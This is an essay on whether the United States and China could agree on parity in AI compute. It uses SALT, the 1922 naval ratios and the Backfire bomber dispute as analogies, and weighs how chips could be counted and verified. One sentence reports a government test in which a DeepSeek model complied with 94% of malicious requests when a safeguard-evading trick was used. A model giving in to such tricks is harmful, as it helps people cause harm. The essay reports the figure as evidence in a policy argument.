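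In a March 1974 report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schlesinger warned that new missiles could raise the throw-weight of the Soviet land-based force from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million. If the missiles carried multiple warheads, the force could have about 7,000 of them, each with a yield of one or two megatons. He feared that a small part of this force could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, which would leave a president with little to attack except Soviet cities.

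Schlesinger's goal, which he called "essential equivalence", was for the two forces to be roughly equal overall, including in throw-weight, without having to match weapon by weapon. They also had to look equal to Americans, the Soviet Union and other countries. This standard was closer to offsetting advantages than Jackson's demand for equal numbers was. But an advantage counted only if it reduced the danger to American missiles, so a lead in small, inaccurate warheads did not count.

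According to the Department of Defense history, officials had disagreed about this danger before Schlesinger took office. In 1972, when only the older SS-9 missile could threaten the American silos, the Joint Chiefs judged a successful first strike on them "extremely difficult, if not impossible". National Security Council staff pointed out that even if the land-based missiles became vulnerable, American submarines could still retaliate. Throw-weight was also likely to become a poorer yardstick. Before the SALT II talks began, the Pentagon's own representatives argued that accuracy would eventually matter more than size, because an accurate missile would not need a large warhead. Similarly, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

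The United States could not get equal throw-weight. Equality at the American level would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap its largest missiles, and equality at the Soviet level would have done little for American security. SALT II limited the throw-weight of missiles and froze the number of heavy-missile launchers, but it did not require equal total throw-weight. Jackson judged that the treaty fell far short of his standard. In the 1979 film *The United States and SALT*, critics complain that the treaty "only appears to be equal", while supporters praise it for ending the Soviet advantage in numbers. The Senate never settled the question, because President Jimmy Carter asked it to delay the debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

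### Sixty per cent and no new bases

An openly unequal agreement had worked better in 1922, at least for a time. Japan's naval planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70% as strong as America's, but American planners insisted on 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% on condition that Britain and the United States limit the defences of their bases in the western Pacific (The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*).

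The bases mattered because a fleet loses strength far from home. It needs fuel and repairs, and some of its ships are always in transit. Suppose that without strong forward bases the United States could bring only 60% of its battleships into action near Japan. Its usable tonnage would fall from 525,000 to 315,000, exactly Japan's allowance, so the two fleets would be equal in the waters Japan cared about.

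Katō overrode strong protests from the naval officers in his delegation. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford a race, and he could cite the ban on fortifications as compensation, according to 1914-1918-online. The Americans gave up little at the time, because Secretary of State Hughes expected Congress to refuse to pay for the fortifications anyway. The ban was also easy to check, because a country cannot hide a new naval base for long.

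### Which yardstick each country would choose

The United States leads on most AI yardsticks, while China leads in electricity and manufacturing. If parity means freezing existing ratios, each country wants to count the areas where it leads. If parity means equal ceilings, each wants to count the areas where its rival leads, because the ceilings will then constrain the rival first.

| Yardstick | Country ahead | Size of the lead | Would propose freezing the ratio | Would propose an equal ceiling |
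|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | United States | About 9 to 1 | United States | China |
| Chip production | United States, if Taiwan's factories count for it | Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | United States | China |
| Memory bandwidth | United States | About 6 to 1 | United States | China |
| Top researchers | United States | 1.5 to 1 in 2022, and shrinking | United States | China |
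| Model capability | United States | Several months | United States | China |
| Electricity generation | China | More than 2 to 1 | China | United States |
| Manufacturing output | China | More than 1.5 to 1 | China | United States |

The larger electricity supply that the table shows for China would not by itself compensate it for accepting fewer chips, because chips and electricity do not offset each other as warheads and launchers were supposed to. A data centre needs both, so its output depends on whichever is scarcer. If country B has ten times the power that its 2 million H100e need, it can still run only 2 million H100e. Its spare power helps only if it gets more chips or if country A runs short of power. For example, if A could get only 9,800 of the 14,000 megawatts that its 10 million H100e need, it could run 7 million of them, and its lead would fall from 5:1 to 3.5:1.

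Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, and it would be much more valuable if China solved its chipmaking problems. A Chinese negotiator would therefore be unwise to accept a permanent limit on chips in exchange for an advantage that China could use only with more chips.

Manufacturing is a better candidate for an offset. A country that can build far more drones and robots may get more military and economic value from a slightly weaker model than its rival gets from a better one. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It thinks that if China put nearly equal models to work faster in its economy and security services, the benefits could more than make up for the models' weaknesses. But to credit China for its factories in a treaty, negotiators would have to agree on how many drones were worth one data centre. American officials could not agree in 1929 on how many light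 cruisers were worth one heavy cruiser, and cruisers are easier to compare than drones and data centres.

### The case against parity

Many Americans who write about AI policy do not want parity by any yardstick. Pilz and Khan want to increase the American lead. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic favors, abilities released in the United States in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030.

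Anthropic gives political and safety reasons. It believes whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them, and that powerful AI would let an authoritarian government automate surveillance and repression that now require many people. It also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. As evidence that Chinese labs are less careful, it notes that only three of the 13 leading labs there had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

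These are good reasons for Americans to prefer a lead, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. Anthropic's three recommendations (tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI) are all ways to preserve or extend the lead. A verified limit on both countries would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because neither could win by doing so. The case for a lead is strongest if no such limit is possible.

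Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before running AI policy towards China under Biden, takes a similar view. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China might then welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on the United States, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior AI to detect any cheating.

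The historical evidence for this strategy is mixed. Fear of American shipyards helped persuade Japan to accept an inferior ratio in 1922, but Japan left the system once that fear had faded. McGuire points out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within nine months to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But according to the Department of Defense history, after stronger American forces made the Soviet Union back down in Cuba, it began the missile build-up that produced the launcher gap of 1972. Pressure may lead China to negotiate or to put even more money into chips.

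### What China might accept

McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe that the Soviet Union's concessions in arms talks contributed to its decline. At the only official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire thinks that Chinese leaders lack the sense of shared danger that Americans and Russians took from the Cuban missile crisis.

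This summary of Chinese thinking comes from McGuire, an American advocate who uses it to argue for more pressure. The distrust he describes may not be peculiar to China, since any country that is behind has reason to suspect a treaty that would keep it there. Van Cleave made much the same complaint about the 1972 agreement. In 1970, while Soviet forces were still growing, the United States reportedly proposed equal ceilings near existing levels, and the Soviet Union showed no interest.

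China might not need equal numbers of chips if, as Harithas argues in writing for CSIS, one large enough cluster is sufficient. It could then accept a smaller total, as long as that total stayed above what the leading training run requires. A country with 2 million H100e could keep up if that run needed 500,000, but not if the requirement rose to 3 million, even if no one had broken the agreement. China would therefore have reason to insist that any ratio of total chips come with a cap on the largest cluster or training run, which would stop the requirement from rising.

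Harithas also expects China to keep its strengths and weaknesses secret. Its national computing network had a target of 300 exaflops for 2025, equal to about 75,000 H100s and roughly a thirtieth of what five American laboratories were expected to have at the end of 2024. He suspects that China may have kept the target low to avoid provoking Washington. He adds that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use would look normal. If he is right, even a generous ratio would have a drawback for China, because it would first have to declare what it owned.

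### Equality at nine to one

Jackson's amendment ruled out only American inferiority, so freezing compute at today's ratio of 9 to 1 in America's favor would easily satisfy a similar demand. But China's leaders could make the same demand. Van Cleave's warning about writing inferiority into law would then apply to China, and only equal limits would satisfy both countries.

Equal limits were feasible in 1974 because the two forces were already close in size. The ceiling of 2,400 was two-thirds of the way from the American level of about 2,200 to the Soviet level of 2,500. The Soviet Union had to give up 4% of its weapons, and the United States could add 9%. If China's compute is 1 and America's is 9, a ceiling two-thirds of the way from the lower level to the higher would be about 6.3. The United States would have to scrap 30% of its compute, while China could expand more than sixfold.

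A ceiling of 9 would let the United States keep all its compute but stop it from adding more while China caught up, which could take more than three years. No one who wants a longer American lead would accept this, although a government that feared the technology more than it feared its rival might. China might also be unable to use its allowance, because its factories make so few chips and export controls limit its imports. Its negotiators would probably not regard the ceiling as equal in practice unless Washington relaxed the controls.

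Equal limits would also subject the two sides to unequal amounts of inspection. In MIRI's scenario for a halt, most of the monitoring falls on the side with more compute. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the United States would own nine of every ten chips that inspectors had to account for. An American senator could reasonably complain that Chinese inspectors would learn far more from such a treaty than American ones. China could reply that the country with the most chips is the most able to break out of the treaty.

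An unequal ratio with compensation, like the one Japan accepted in 1922, therefore looks more achievable than equal totals. The compensation would have to matter to China and be as easy to check as a naval base. A promise not to use AI in certain cyberattacks would matter, but China could not easily check it. Looser export controls would meet both conditions, since Chinese companies would know at once whether the chips or chipmaking machines had arrived. But they would shrink the American advantage the ratio was meant to preserve, and McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks.

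## Where the borderline cases fall: the Backfire bomber and commercial chips

Before two countries can agree on a ratio or a ceiling, they must decide what to count, and some items are hard to classify. One of the longest arguments in the SALT II talks was over a Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. The treaty limited heavy bombers, the long-range aircraft that each superpower could use against the other's territory. The Backfire could strike Western Europe and attack aircraft carriers, but American officials disagreed about whether it could also reach the United States. A similar question arises in AI over a chip that selects advertisements today but could help train a frontier model next month.

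### How far the Backfire could fly

American analysts had to work out the bomber's range from photographs. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* explains that they measured the aircraft in satellite images, calculated how much fuel would fit inside, and made assumptions about its engines and flight path. By 1976 they had reached very different answers:

| Source | Range (nautical miles) |
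|---|---|
| US Air Force | 5,400 |
| CIA and State Department | 3,525 to 4,150 |
| Actual range, known after the Cold War | 3,700 |

The older, higher estimates assumed that fuel filled most of the available space and that the engines performed like an improved version of a supersonic airliner's. The CIA dropped these assumptions after obtaining new intelligence, which may have included signals from test flights. An intelligence officer wrote at the time that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

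Bill Sweetman, a British aviation journalist, and a colleague made their own estimate of the Backfire's fuel load by tracing a grainy published photograph. They reasoned that the thin outer wings held little fuel and that tanks too far forward would unbalance the aircraft. They arrived at 50 tonnes, and a Tupolev fact sheet later gave 54. McDonnell Douglas had reached similar numbers for the CIA. One of its engineers told Sweetman that George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had threatened the company's fighter contract to make it change them.

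Every Backfire the Americans had seen by 1976 had a probe for refuelling in flight, but the Soviet Union had few tankers. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) reports that even without refuelling, the bomber could probably just manage a one-way, high-altitude mission over the United States and land in a third country.

The Defense Department's arms-control staff called the Backfire either the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber. A more exact range would not have settled the argument, because officials also disagreed about whether to classify the bomber by what it could do or by what the Soviet Union meant to do with it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count it because it could reach the United States. The State Department pointed out that the Soviet Union was assigning it to units that would attack Europe and shipping.

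### Five years of offers

The Soviet Union insisted that the Backfire was a medium bomber and did not belong in the talks. Brezhnev gave President Ford his personal word in 1975 that it could not be used against the United States. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to exclude the bomber, because under a fixed ceiling each Backfire counted would have meant giving up another weapon.

Counting the Backfire would have caused trouble for the United States too. If a marginal ability to reach America was enough for a bomber to count, Soviet negotiators could have revived their old demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. State Department officials thought the United States would lose far more than it gained.

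Henry Kissinger took two compromises to Moscow in January 1976. The first would have counted every Backfire except the 120 already built. The second would have counted no Backfires but capped their number at 275 until 1982. Both were tied to limits on American cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union accepted neither.

Jimmy Carter's administration gave up on counting the Backfire and instead sought limits, at various times, on its production, Arctic bases, training and the tankers that could accompany it. Carter also reserved the right to build an equivalent American aircraft, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not want one.

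The two sides settled the Backfire question at the Vienna summit in June 1979. SALT II's totals did not include the bomber, but Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not enable it to operate at intercontinental distances, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not raise the "present rate" of production. Carter asked him to confirm that this meant 30 a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. The argument continued into the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure and described it as another Soviet concession.

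### An assurance that critics could not accept

The assurances gave the treaty's opponents an argument that voters could easily follow. In the statement, the Soviet Union promised not to give the bomber an ability that American officials believed it already had, if only just. A draft report by the Senate Armed Services Committee therefore called the statement false, and added that the Soviet programme would continue much as it would have without an agreement. A House panel objected that limits on how the Soviet Union used the bomber in peacetime would mean nothing in a war. Europeans had a different complaint, which Croker quotes: "while a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans".

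The treaty's defenders replied that the bomber added little to the threat from Soviet missiles, which could already destroy every important American target. Senator Sam Nunn thought it would be foolish to use such a good naval and European strike aircraft against the United States. The production limit also restricted how many Backfires could join the Soviet long-range bomber force. Croker, an Air Force colonel, thought the Senate should approve the treaty despite the Backfire. He also concluded that the years spent improving the assurances had achieved little politically.

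The production pledge, at least, could be checked. CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) used satellite photographs from each summer to count the aircraft at the factory, test centres and airfields. The Soviet Union built 30, 31, 31 and 30 in the four years after the pledge. During the ratification debate, Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether building 31 or 32 in a year would justify leaving the treaty. In practice, the one extra aircraft in each of two years made no military difference.

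The same count partly supports the critics. Satellite images had shown only 22 new Backfires in the year before the pledge, down from 31 the year before. The pledge to hold production at the "present rate" therefore allowed the Soviet Union to build more bombers than it had in the previous twelve months.

The two countries reached much the same settlement in the 1991 START I treaty. The Soviet Union promised not to equip the Backfire for in-flight refuelling and to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes this promise as politically but not legally binding. The limit required no cuts, since the Soviet Union built just under 500 Backfires.

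### Four ways to treat a borderline item

Negotiators can count a borderline item in full, count it in part, leave it out, or leave it out but limit its numbers or use. All four options were proposed for the Backfire. A Senate committee rejected an amendment for partial counting, which would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a heavy bomber and each American FB-111, a smaller bomber, as half of one.

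The choice would have changed how many weapons the Soviet Union had to give up. Besides its 2,348 missile launchers, it had 156 heavy bombers in the agreed figures for November 1978 that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, or 2,504 weapons in total. With the 131 Backfires that satellites had found by July 1979, the options compare as follows:

| Treatment of the Backfire | Supporters | Soviet total | Cut needed to reach 2,250 |
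|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2,635 | 385 |
| Count as three-quarters | Backers of the rejected amendment | 2,602 | 352 |
| Leave out | Soviet Union | 2,504 | 254 |
| Leave out, with limits | Carter and Brezhnev, 1979 | 2,504 | 254 |

Counting the Backfire in full would have increased the Soviet cuts by half. The last two rows have the same total, but without a production limit the Soviet Union could have built as many Backfires as it liked.

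### Who uses the world's AI chips

Most AI chips may be borderline items in the same sense. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Its September update gives a central estimate for each:

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100e) |
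|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 |

Not all of the world's 20 million H100e were running by then, because new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and the developers used 51%. The finding that the developers use a minority therefore depends partly on how quickly data centres install their chips.

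The rest of the computing power has many uses. Google says about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's models. By outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for video, biology and robotics use much of the remainder.

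Some of this work is hard to classify, such as when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the chips. Epoch AI leaves this computing power out, but thinks including such services would raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals by roughly a quarter each. The five developers' share would then rise from 38% to about 43%.

An exemption for everyone else would also cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the top two developers start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing power each year, as OpenAI has done, while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

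### What counts as an AI chip

Drafters could define the borderline by a chip's performance instead of its user. *Article II* of MIRI's draft treaty does this with a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 times 16, or 15,840. Multiplying by the number of bits avoids some arguments about which arithmetic to count, because a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score. But like a count in H100e, the score doesn't measure memory speed.

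American export controls have used the same score. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip that scored 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's score, needed a licence for sale to China. Some data-centre chips that scored lower also needed one if they packed enough performance into a small area. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China that scored below 4,800. A treaty threshold would probably encourage the same kind of redesign.

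MIRI's draft has no such line for a single chip. It defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, but the term may also include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed, and a more precise definition is left to an annex. It is therefore unclear whether powerful gaming cards count as AI chips. These cards have less memory than data-centre chips, so a large model needs more of them. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the 35-gigabyte model from the earlier inference example would fit on one H100 but need two RTX 5090s.

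The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as more than 16 H100e of chips that are in one place, joined by fast links, or working together. An internet café with 50 RTX 4090s would have almost 17 H100e, so it would be covered if the annex classed gaming cards as AI chips. The definition makes no exception for commercial use, so a large enough group of chips would be covered even if it were used only to recommend videos.

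### One stock counted four ways

Take countries A and B again, with 10 million and 2 million H100e in their data centres. Suppose frontier developers use 4 million of A's chips and 1.2 million of B's, while other companies use the remaining 6 million and 0.8 million. The last column shows what A would have to give up under an equal ceiling of 4 million:

| Treatment of other companies' chips | A's count | B's count | Ratio | A must give up |
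|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 10 million | 2 million | 5 to 1 | 6 million chips |
| Count at a quarter | 5.5 million | 1.4 million | 3.9 to 1 | 1.5 million frontier chips, or all 6 million others |
| Leave out | 4 million | 1.2 million | 3.3 to 1 | Nothing |
| Leave out, but cap at present numbers | 4 million | 1.2 million | 3.3 to 1 | Nothing |

The ratio changes only because frontier developers use a different share of the chips in each country. If B's frontier developers also used 40% of its chips, the ratio would stay at 5 to 1 in every row. If they used only 20%, leaving out the other chips would raise the ratio to 10 to 1. An exemption for commercial chips could therefore help either side, and negotiators couldn't tell which without knowing how the rival used its chips.

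Consumer cards could move the ratio further. Suppose each country also has 30 million gaming computers, each with a card worth a tenth of an H100. Counting them would add 3 million H100e to both totals and reduce the ratio from 5:1 to 2.6:1. Country B would look much stronger, although its government could hardly train a frontier model on cards spread across millions of homes.

### Changing a bomber's role and a data centre's

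The Backfire settlement relied on a bomber's role changing slowly. American intelligence agencies judged in 1976 that if the Soviet Union assigned many Backfires to missions against the United States, it would almost certainly improve the aircraft or deploy suitable tankers. Carter's officials told the Senate that the United States could detect tankers being paired with the bombers. The United States would therefore probably have had some warning of a change in the bomber's role.

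A data centre with free chips can switch to different work within hours, because the operator only has to load new software. If existing customers must be moved elsewhere first, the switch may take weeks, but in neither case does it need new equipment that a satellite could photograph. Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, like chatbots, and the company could move chips from one to the other without telling anyone outside. Chips can also change users by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Both companies are frontier developers, so the deal would not have changed a count of frontier developers' computing power, but a similar deal with an ordinary cloud provider would have.

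A promise about how a country uses its commercial chips would therefore be less reassuring than Brezhnev's promise about refuelling. A promise to limit their number would be more reliable, as his production limit was. In the example, exempting A's 6 million commercial chips would let A multiply its frontier computing power by 2.5 almost at once. Capping those chips at 6 million would at least stop A from adding more exempt chips and switching them all later, so B would know that A's frontier total could not exceed 10 million.

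Consumer cards are closer to the Backfire, because a government that wanted to train a frontier model on them would first have to bring them together. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s, along with buildings, power and fast links between them. A treaty could reasonably leave individual cards out of the count and limit how many anyone may put in one place.

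## Which yardsticks can be checked

A cap on commercial chips, or on anything else, reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm the number. Inspectors would have to check that a country's declaration is accurate and complete. Completeness is much harder to prove, because nobody can search a whole country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security. The two conflict because an inspector who sees enough to confirm a number may also see valuable secrets.

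Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy, *How to Catch a GPU*, divides verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think governments could manage the first two with on-site inspectors and control of the chip supply. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits get lower, yet most of the eight proposals they compare focus on chips inspectors already know about.

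### Chips and factories

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing hardware one of the most promising places to check what developers do, partly because frontier AI requires it. An inspector would begin with production records. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so auditors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip.

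A registry of those chips tracks how many each country should have. If country B declares 2 million chips at the start, receives 600,000 and scraps 200,000 in front of inspectors, it should have 2.4 million. Inspectors can visit the data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show whether any are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in.

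Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. If the round trip takes a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This would require chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

Neither method corrects a false opening declaration, and outsiders don't know China's present chip stock to within a factor of two. Factories are easier to check than stocks. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would still have to enter a known factory to learn how many of its chips are for AI.

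### Searching for undeclared sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that searched satellite images for such sites and, in its test, found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the smaller ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Electricity companies' records could help, but only if the companies co-operate.

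Detection gets much less reliable for sites below 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e going undetected if a government were actively hiding it. Ownership records narrow the search by linking about 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain unexplained after further work. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

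A search that can miss 10,000 H100s is adequate for checking a ratio of national totals or a high training ceiling, but useless for a low ceiling. Those chips would be only 0.5% of country B's 2 million. At 40% utilisation, they would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about three days to reach 10^24, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Small sites could in principle be combined for one training run, but the largest successful decentralised run has so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

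### What satellites showed at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without co-operation. Epoch AI published a study of it on 6 November 2026. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so Epoch AI measures cooling equipment in satellite images and calculates how much power that equipment could support, as its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. It also uses permits and company statements where it can find them.

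Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site building by building:

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated power for computing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, cooling fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |

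The analysts could see the buildings, the cooling towers and the coloured traces that moving fans leave in an image. They could also see that one of the site's three zones lacked the cooling AI usually needs. But they had to infer everything about the chips. They based their conclusion that the buildings hold Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C partly on which chips were available, and they assumed the racks are about 76% full because that is the reported rate for the wider Horinger area.

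Each step adds error. According to TechSpot, the institute itself warns that uncertainty about fan speed could double or halve an estimate. Horinger's 170 megawatts could therefore be anything from 85 to 340, and its 81,000 H100e from about 40,000 to 160,000. Full racks would raise the central estimate to about 107,000. The assumed type of chip matters as much. Cooling and other equipment typically add 30% to a site's power, which would bring Horinger to about 220 megawatts. An analyst who assumed that this power supplied Nvidia H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would count nearly 160,000 of them.

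That is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2, since even at twice Epoch AI's estimate it would have only 14% of the capacity. But if a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100e, the images could not show whether Huawei was complying. They could still expose a badly false declaration, and a single site visit could resolve the remaining uncertainty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly recommends satellite images as one method among several.

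### Checking a training run

Power use doesn't reveal what chips are computing, so Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for how the chips' time is spent. The owner records every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run.

The share of a site's work that inspectors must account for depends on the limit set for a training run. In 30 days, a site with 100,000 H100s can supply 72 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the month's work to rule one out. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours, more than the site could supply in nine months.

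Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. A laboratory saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its start, run the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. If 2% of the intervals were false, repeating 150 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. But the inspectors would be handling the laboratory's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

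Inspectors could also try to classify a chip's work from outside measurements, such as variations in its power use. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to mislead the inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the links between machines, which would largely confine chips to inference. Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside connection only fast enough for text. Inspectors would not need to see any code, though reinforcement learning would be harder to prevent this way than other training.

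The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it would confirm | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Where chips are | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Satellite images | Large sites and their approximate power | In use |
| Limits on links | That chips cannot efficiently join a large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Location signals | Where chips are, without a visit | Needs more secure chips |
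| A secure processor beside each chip | That the chip is doing the declared job | Research |
| Repeating parts of a run | That a declared run is genuine | Research; needs a trusted data centre |
| Classifying work from power use | What kind of job is running | Research; doubtful against a state |

Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* still put similar monitoring technology one to two years away. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for this kind of equipment, but it is a working draft and includes a request for engineers to point out mistakes.

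Scher and Thiergart nonetheless conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for much of the missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a blunter fallback, in which the operator switches off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. Neither work settles whether Washington and Beijing would accept such measures, since Koopmanschap and Barten leave out sovereignty and Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will.

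### What auditors would need to see inside a company

Auditors need a company's job records, and some proof that its customers are genuine, to check how much of its computing power it uses for customers. They also need to know about every running copy of its models. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the model file so that it cannot leave a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

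The checks could also compromise customers' privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, through taps on data-centre cables. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use stayed private.

Algorithms are the hardest part of the production chain to observe. A better training method may be a few lines of code, and a run that uses it can draw as much power as one that does not. Auditors could examine code and data and repeat experiments. They could also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart consider likely to work for many kinds of claim. An interview might reveal that a laboratory has a new method, but it would be unlikely to show whether the method saves half the computation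 or nine-tenths.

Testing a model is easier than proving it is the right model. Some chips have a sealed mode that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data secret from both. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the model they test is identical to the one the company deploys. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Inspectors also couldn't use the sealed mode to detect a stronger model that the laboratory has never submitted. Lead time compares the best model on each side, so it has the same weakness.

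### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines most of these methods in a single design called Plan A. The group presents it as a scenario of what governments should do, not as a forecast.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Both declare their computing power and send auditors to the chip factories to make sure new chips go only to licensed customers. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records, and the group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them. Those chips move to "whitesites", data centres that the other country can inspect. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and laboratories publish how they train their models. The two countries raise a common ceiling on capability until 2035, pause at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

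The checks would be cheap compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the cost of the first monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The two countries enter the deal unequal. In a passage of the scenario quoted in the critique, the United States has "a significant advantage in compute" in 2029, with no figure given, and China signs because it fears falling further behind. Parity under Plan A means a shared capability ceiling, and the plan does not try to equalise the two countries' chips. It enforces the ceiling partly by counting chips, which inspectors can check, whereas they mostly can't check capability. Kokotajlo expects that slower, open research would also let other countries catch up.

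Plan A can tolerate some cheating. If country B hid 1.5% of its 2 million H100e, it would have 30,000, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in a day and defeat a treaty like MIRI's. Under Plan A, the hidden project would have to outpace open projects with far more chips. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, reports an estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success in this scenario.

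Both estimates depend on algorithms. Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress and get most of its improvement from extra chips, because a sudden efficiency gain would help a small hidden project most. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that the plan leaves researchers free to share their discoveries. Open research makes violations in known laboratories easier to spot, but it also gives a hidden project every useful result. The scenario includes an example of this problem when a Chinese company comes close to a breakthrough.

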